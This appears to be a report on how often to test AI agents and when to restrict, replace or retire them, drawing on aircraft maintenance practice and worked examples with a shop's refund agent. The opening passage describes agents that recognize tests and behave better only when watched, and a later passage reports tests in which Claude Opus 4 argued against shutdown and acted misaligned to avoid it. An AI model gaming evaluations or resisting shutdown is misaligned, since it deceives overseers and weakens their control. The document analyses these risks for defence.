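Repeating a test more often does not help if the agent behaves differently whenever it recognizes one. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks. It recognizes 80% of test tasks as tests and always follows the rule in those, but behaves as usual in the other 20%. The test will measure a violation rate of about 0.2%. If the operator accepts anything below 0.5%, the agent will usually pass a large test, whether the operator runs it twice a year or every week.

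In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI reports replaying the scenario of its cybersecurity incident with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also reports more signs that the model recognized evaluations.

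Anthropic's and Google's frameworks both allow for models that can undermine testing or oversight. Anthropic makes no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing." Google has a threshold for models that can discover details of their own situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including risk from its own internal use, but does not say how often.

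Test recognition distorts comparisons between two models more than comparisons of the same model over time. If the weights, prompt and tools stay the same, the model probably recognizes the same share of tests each time, so a rise in the measured rate from 0.2% to 0.4% is still a sign that something has changed. But a successor that also breaks the rule in 1% of real tasks and recognizes 95% of tests would score 0.05%, making it look four times as safe as the old model while behaving no better with customers.

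Auditing real work avoids part of the problem because the tasks are not staged. The shop can also build tests from recorded requests, with real spelling mistakes and order histories, so that they are harder to tell from ordinary work. But an agent may act differently if it has learned that clerks read its transcripts. Some staged tests are also still necessary, because the operator needs to know how the agent responds to a request for help with a weapon before a real customer makes one. The operator should treat a good result from a staged test as weaker evidence when the model shows signs of recognizing the test.

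### Comparing the policies on one fault

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day and develops a fault that reveals another customer's order in one request out of 900, or about 11 times a day. The shop can look for the fault with a full test of 3,000 varied requests or audit 200 real requests every day. Grading one request takes two minutes. The shop makes ten known changes a year.

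| Policy | Average time undetected | Leaks before detection | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every six months | 91 days | 1,010 | 200 |
| Full test every month | 15 days | 170 | 1,200 |
| Full test every six months and after every known change | 37 days | 410 | 1,200 |
| Daily audit of 200 requests | 5 days | 50 | 2,400 |
| Daily audit, and a full test after every known change | 2 days | 20 | 3,400 |

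A fault that can start on any day waits half an interval on average for the next full test, which gives 91 days and 15 days. For the third policy, the table assumes that 60% of faults come from known changes and that the retest finds them before any customer is affected. The other 40% wait for the scheduled test:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 91 ≈ 37 days

Each daily audit has a 20% chance of including at least one leak (1 − (899/900)^200 = 0.20), so it takes about five days on average to find one. About 1% of faults would go undetected for more than 20 days.

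The table depends on several other assumptions. Each fault continues until the shop finds it, and the shop then repairs it immediately. A clerk recognizes every leak. A full test always finds the fault, which is nearly true, since 3,000 requests would reveal it 96% of the time. Each day's audit is independent of the last.

The third policy, retesting after changes, looks worse here than monthly testing at the same cost, but this depends on the share of faults that come from known changes. If the share were 90%, the third policy would leave faults undetected for 9 days on average, and it beats monthly testing at any share above about 84%. The shop can estimate its own share from the repair log. The average also doesn't show that 60% of faults reach no customers under the third policy, while nearly every fault reaches some under monthly testing.

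Now suppose the fault is ten times rarer and affects one request in 9,000. A full test finds it only 28% of the time, and the daily audit has a 2.2% chance. If each test detects a fault with probability q and the interval is T days, the average delay is:

average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2)

The six-monthly test now takes about 550 days on average to find the fault, the monthly test 91 and the daily audit 45. The audit still finds the fault after about 50 leaks, because it covers 2% of requests and so has a 2% chance of catching each leak. If 50 leaks are too many, the shop has to audit more requests or block the leaks before they happen.

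The audit has no advantage for faults it cannot detect. Suppose the clerks' screen hides attachments, and 20% of faults leak data only through attachments. The audit alone would never find those faults. If a full test every six months also opens every attachment, the average time to detect a fault is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 91, or about 22 days. The scheduled test is the slowest method, and it is worth keeping here only because it checks attachments and the audit does not.

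The formula is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to test less often in order to test better. A careful test every six months that finds every problem has an average delay of 91 days. A rushed test every three months that finds half of them has an average delay of 137 days. Quarterly testing has the shorter average delay only if each test finds more than two-thirds of the problems the careful test would find. This assumes that a problem missed once is just as likely to be found the next time. If the rushed test always leaves out the same elicitation method, it will never find the problems that only that method would reveal.

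### Lengthening intervals on evidence

Airlines faced a similar lack of data whenever a new aircraft entered service. Age exploration let them begin without knowing the right interval. Planners start with cautious intervals, and mechanics then examine the units that have run longest, often when these are already in the shop for another reason. If the units show little deterioration, the planners lengthen the interval and look again, as the US Navy did with the F-4J's depot overhauls. If the mechanics find a problem, the planners shorten the interval or change the task.

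An operator can do the same with evaluations. It might begin with a full test every month, record what each test finds, and use the logs to work out when each fault began. The difficulty is knowing how many clean tests justify a longer interval. If D days of operation pass without a fault, the highest plausible hazard is about 3/D per day. With tests every T days, the share of time spent with an undetected fault is then at most about:

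(3/D) × T/2

To keep this below 5%, D has to be at least 30 times T:

| Proposed interval | Fault-free days needed | With one deployment | With ten independent deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 900 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 60 days | 1,800 | 4.9 years | 6 months |
| 90 days | 2,700 | 7.4 years | 9 months |
| 182 days | 5,460 | 15 years | 18 months |

Like the earlier estimates for safeguards, this estimate assumes a constant hazard and a test that finds every fault. By this estimate, a single shop would need 15 years of tests without a fault to justify testing every six months, which helps explain why published intervals are based on convenience. The shop could accept a higher limit for minor faults or pool its records with others.

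Pooling records works less well for AI than for aircraft engines. Ten shops that use the same model from the same supplier may all fail on the day the supplier changes it, so their records provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. And if each shop replaces its model every few months, evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one. After such a change, the shop should return to short intervals for tests of the model's behavior. It can keep the longer intervals already justified for parts that stayed the same, such as the program that limits payments, once it has confirmed that they still work with the new model.

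Lengthening the interval for a few deployments first is also safer. If a company runs the agent in ten countries, it could test two of them every 60 days and the rest every 30. If those two develop long-lasting faults that monthly testing would have caught early, the company learns this while the late detection affects only two countries. Low-risk deployments should go first, because the company does not yet know whether the longer interval is safe.

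How often to test for dangerous abilities depends on how fast a model's measured performance approaches a limit. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should reach an alert threshold before it becomes dangerous. It may test more often if progress is too fast for the gap between the two levels. This gap works like a P–F interval. Suppose the critical level is a score of 50, the alert threshold is 35, and better tools have never raised the score of an unchanged model by more than 3 points a month. At that rate, a model needs at least five months to get from 35 to 50. If new safeguards take two months to build, the developer has to test at least every three months. If the fastest growth rises to 5 points a month, the model could get from 35 to 50 in three months, and the developer has to test at least every month.

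Age exploration would supply the growth rate in that calculation. Before lengthening the interval from three months to six, a developer could publish how much each unchanged model's scores had changed between earlier evaluations and how close they came to the limit. Small changes and a wide margin would support the longer interval. But tools can improve in jumps, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, and no interval protects against a single jump larger than the margin. A developer that learns of a tool that produces such a jump should test its deployed models with it immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled evaluation.

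## Deciding when to restrict, replace or retire a system

When a test or incident reveals a problem, the operator must decide whether to repair the system, restrict it or take it out of service. Age rarely determines that decision for a whole AI system. But RCM allows two kinds of life limit for parts, and some components of an AI deployment qualify for one of them.

### Safe-life and economic-life limits

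Under a safe-life limit, operators retire a critical part long before the age at which any part failed in testing. The manufacturer runs sample parts until they break, then sets the limit at a small fraction of their average life. Turbine disks are a typical example, because metal fatigue weakens them and a disk that bursts in flight can destroy the aircraft.

A life limit works only for simple items whose failure ages cluster. Suppose test disks last 30,000 flights on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the manufacturer sets the limit at 10,000. If their lives follow a bell curve, practically no disk will fail before the limit. If an item has the same average life but a constant hazard, 28% will fail before 10,000 flights (1 − exp(−1/3) = 0.28), and a shorter limit would not lower the risk per flight.

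An economic-life limit is for parts whose failure costs money but endangers nobody. Setting one requires records showing that the hazard rises with age, and a calculation showing that the failures it prevents would cost more than the extra replacements, as for the turbine engine on curve C.

| Component | How age matters | Does a life limit make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificate or access key | It works until its expiry date and then fails | Yes; renew it well before the date |
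| Saved order status | The parcel may have moved since the agent looked it up | Yes, if a wrong status costs more than frequent lookups |
| Unsupported software | Nobody repairs newly discovered security flaws | Usually; replace it before support ends |
| Rented model | The supplier switches it off on an announced date | Yes, but the date is the supplier's choice |
| Model weights | They do not wear | Rarely; only if the operator's records show a typical failure age |

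The saved order status is a borderline case because its hazard may be constant. Refreshing it still helps because, like a scheduled safeguard test, it limits how long an unnoticed error lasts.

A safe-life limit for a whole model would require models to fail at similar ages, and the clinical models that researchers followed for years did not. An economic-life limit is more plausible for a forecasting model that loses accuracy steadily, if the operator can measure the loss and knows what retraining costs.

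### When no maintenance task is enough

If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task reduces the risk enough, RCM requires a redesign. An operator that rents a model usually cannot redesign the model itself, but it can change what the system is able to do:

| Option | Example for the refund agent | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Payments of up to $50 instead of $200 | Small wrong payments |
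| Human approval | A clerk approves every payment | Errors that the clerk misses |
| Fewer uses | Clothing returns only | Failures on clothing returns |
| Replacement | A different model, or fixed rules without AI | Faults in the new system |
| Withdrawal | Clerks handle every request | Clerks' mistakes and slower refunds |

The choice depends on how much the risk has to be reduced. Suppose a shop's AI agent has one episode a year in which it refunds the same order repeatedly, and the shop will accept only one every 100 years. A clerk who catches 90% of these episodes would still miss about one every ten years. A program that blocks refunds totaling more than the customer paid prevents these episodes for as long as it works, and the shop can test it on a schedule.

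NIST gives similar advice in the playbook for its AI risk management framework, which it is now updating. NIST's *Manage* suggests that organizations consider partly automated or non-automated alternatives. It also advises asking users and other affected people how decommissioning a model might harm them.

Under a NIST provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, organizations should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and should make clear who is responsible. NIST adds that such performance does not always increase risk, so organizations need to decide how to respond but do not always need to shut the system down.

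Withdrawing a system requires a fallback that can handle its workload. If the refund agent settles 7,000 requests a day and a clerk needs three minutes for each, replacing it would take 350 hours of work a day, or about 44 full-time clerks. A shop without that many clerks could suspend payments above a certain amount and let the rest continue. It should decide this in advance and name an employee who can order the suspension at any hour.

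### Grounds for retirement that do not depend on age

An operator can define its grounds for retirement before it needs them, along with the records that would show each one:

| Ground | Record that would show it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures without warning | Incident reports, with monitor readings that stayed normal until the failure | Block the action or stop the agent |
| Recurrence after repair | Repair log and failure rates before and after each repair | Restrict the affected task |
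| Evidence no longer covers actual use | Request logs compared with the operating envelope | Send untested kinds of request to clerks |
| Lost safeguard | A failed safeguard test, or notice that a supplier has removed a filter | Suspend whatever the safeguard protected |
| End of supplier support | The supplier's notice and shutdown date | Test a replacement |

A severe failure may justify action after a single event. If the agent has one in its first year, the true rate could plausibly be from one every 40 years to more than five a year, and waiting for a better estimate means accepting more failures. The shop should instead find out how the failure happened and whether anything now prevents it. If nothing does, the shop should remove the permission that made the failure possible.

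If double payments continue at the same rate after several repairs, the shop probably misunderstands the cause and has reason to replace the payment step or take it away from the agent.

An agent's tests can stop covering how people use it, even when the agent itself has no fault. Suppose a shop's agent makes 3 wrong payments per 1,000 requests for products it was tested on, but 20% of requests now concern food deliveries, which the shop never tested. If the agent gets 20 per 1,000 of those wrong, the overall rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 per 1,000. The shop could solve the problem by sending food requests to clerks, without retiring the agent.

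### A hospital switches off its sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

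Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, a case of concept drift. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the letter, made the decision.

Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first case. It then climbed to 11%, 15% and 21% in successive weeks. If Michigan's figures followed this average, an alarm set at 13% could have gone off up to two weeks before the hospital acted.

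These figures confirm the nurses' complaint about volume, but they do not show that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not measure the model's accuracy. The pause was still defensible. Even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched, and hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

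The model also had problems before the pandemic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes a study of Michigan patients from December 2018 to October 2019, in which the model's AUC was 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Since 7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, only about one in eight patients with an alert had it. An earlier local test could have given the hospital grounds to restrict the model before the pandemic. By pausing the model, the hospital also lost fewer useful warnings than it would have lost with a more accurate one.

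### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI gave no transition period and that one goal was to spare users from choosing between models. Many users objected. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers. By August 12, it was back for all of them, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

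OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, 15 days before it took effect on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved those qualities in newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, including free users who had not regained access, the share among those who could choose the model was higher.

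The second withdrawal was more gradual. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, after which those versions moved automatically to newer models.

Two studies examined the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and 27% described emotional attachment. Lai considers the loss of choice a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest, but the data show only an association. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the protest's hashtag, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general.

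Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analyzed 61,846 posts with the same hashtag through March 2026 and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. These posts also come mostly from people who cared enough to post, but they show that an operator can miss a loss that its benchmarks do not measure.

OpenAI had a safety concern but did not cite a rising failure rate for either withdrawal. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency." The people most at risk from such failures may also be the ones a sudden removal hurts most. A restriction can address the risk earlier. By September 2025, for example, ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had chosen. Wu notes that this switching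 also became part of the controversy.

Withdrawal can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and engaged in misaligned behavior when it had no other way to avoid shutdown. These tests do not show how often this would happen in a real deployment, but an operator can reduce the risk with little effort by revoking an agent's payment and system access before starting the shutdown.

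### How much notice suppliers give

A customer that rents a model has to replace it when the supplier retires it, even if it still works well. Suppliers call a model "deprecated" once they have announced its retirement but still let customers use it.

| Supplier and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
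| OpenAI, preview models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its deprecation page gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice."

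Notice periods can also change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice. A customer should therefore plan for the shortest notice it might receive, and check whether its contract guarantees more notice than the public policy does.

According to the current version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to make room for new ones. The eleven retired models with a date in their names were retired 12 to 25 months after that date. These intervals reflect Anthropic's decisions about capacity and are not evidence that the models wore out. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again.

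Requests to a model fail after its retirement date. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some Claude models, so a customer that uses a Claude model through either company has to check that company's schedule. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, which a program could read every day and pass to the employee responsible.

### What a replacement can break

Replacing a model can break software that worked with the old one. Many programs set a model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. Newer Claude models reject requests that change this setting from its default, so a program that changes it would fail on every request until somebody edits the program. This failure is easy to find in a test, and fixing it before the old model's retirement date avoids an outage.

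Customers who have fine-tuned a supplier's model have less time to replace it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on. Its existing fine-tuning customers cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027, eight days before GPT-4o leaves the API. A customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o that waits for the shutdown will lose that model and be unable to train a replacement on the same service.

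Both suppliers advise customers to test the replacement on their own work before switching. With 60 days' notice, the refund shop could spend two weeks on tests, two on repairs and four on a staged release. That leaves four days to spare, so it is safer to start testing likely successors before the supplier announces a date.

### When a replacement breaks even

When the shop is free to choose, a lower failure rate does not automatically justify a switch, because the new agent may fail more often at first. Let r₀ be the old agent's failure rate, r₁ the new agent's long-run rate, and rₑ the new agent's raised rate during an early period of E days. With constant traffic, the two agents have caused equally many failures after t days when:

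r₀ × t = rₑ × E + r₁ × (t − E)

Solving for t gives the break-even time:

t = E × (rₑ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

Suppose the old agent makes 3 wrong payments per 1,000 requests. The new one makes 6 per 1,000 in its first 14 days and 2 per 1,000 after that. At 10,000 requests a day, the switch causes 30 extra wrong payments a day for 14 days, or 420 in total. It then prevents 10 a day, so the shop needs another 42 days, until day 56, to offset the extra errors.

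| New agent's rate in first 14 days | New agent's long-run rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | Day 35 |
| 6 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | Day 56 |
| 12 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | Day 140 |
| 6 per 1,000 | 2.8 per 1,000 | Day 224 |
| 6 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | Never |

In the last row, an operator replaces a working agent on a schedule, even though the new one is no better. Each replacement causes 420 wrong payments that the shop never recovers.

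If testing and integration cost $6,000 and the average wrong payment costs $40, they add the equivalent of 150 wrong payments. With a long-run rate of 2 per 1,000, break-even moves from day 56 to day 71.

The new agent also has to stay in service long enough to break even. When Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on April 20, 2026, it recommended Haiku 4.5, which it had promised to keep available until at least October 15. A customer that switched on the last day could count on having it for 178 days. That is long enough for a replacement that breaks even on day 56 but too short for one that needs 224 days. Haiku 4.5 was still available in December, but the customer could not have known in April that it would be.

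A staged release may reduce the early losses. If the early period lasts 14 days regardless of traffic, sending only 5% of requests to the new agent then cuts the extra wrong payments from 420 to 21. But if the rate falls only because staff find and repair faults as they come up in requests, the shop may need the same 140,000 requests to get through the early period, which would take 280 days at 5% of traffic.

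The calculation also depends on rates that the shop knows only roughly. To distinguish 2 wrong payments per 1,000 from 3 reliably, it would have to grade about 39,000 separate requests for each agent, which would take about 1,300 hours per agent at two minutes a request. The shop may need fewer requests if it runs both agents on the same ones. If the expected gain is small, it is usually better to keep the old agent until the supplier sets a retirement date.

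The shop should calculate break-even separately for each severity class, so that having fewer $40 mistakes does not offset a new risk of data leaks. If the old agent has a severe failure that the shop cannot prevent, the shop should restrict or stop the agent immediately, even if no replacement is ready.
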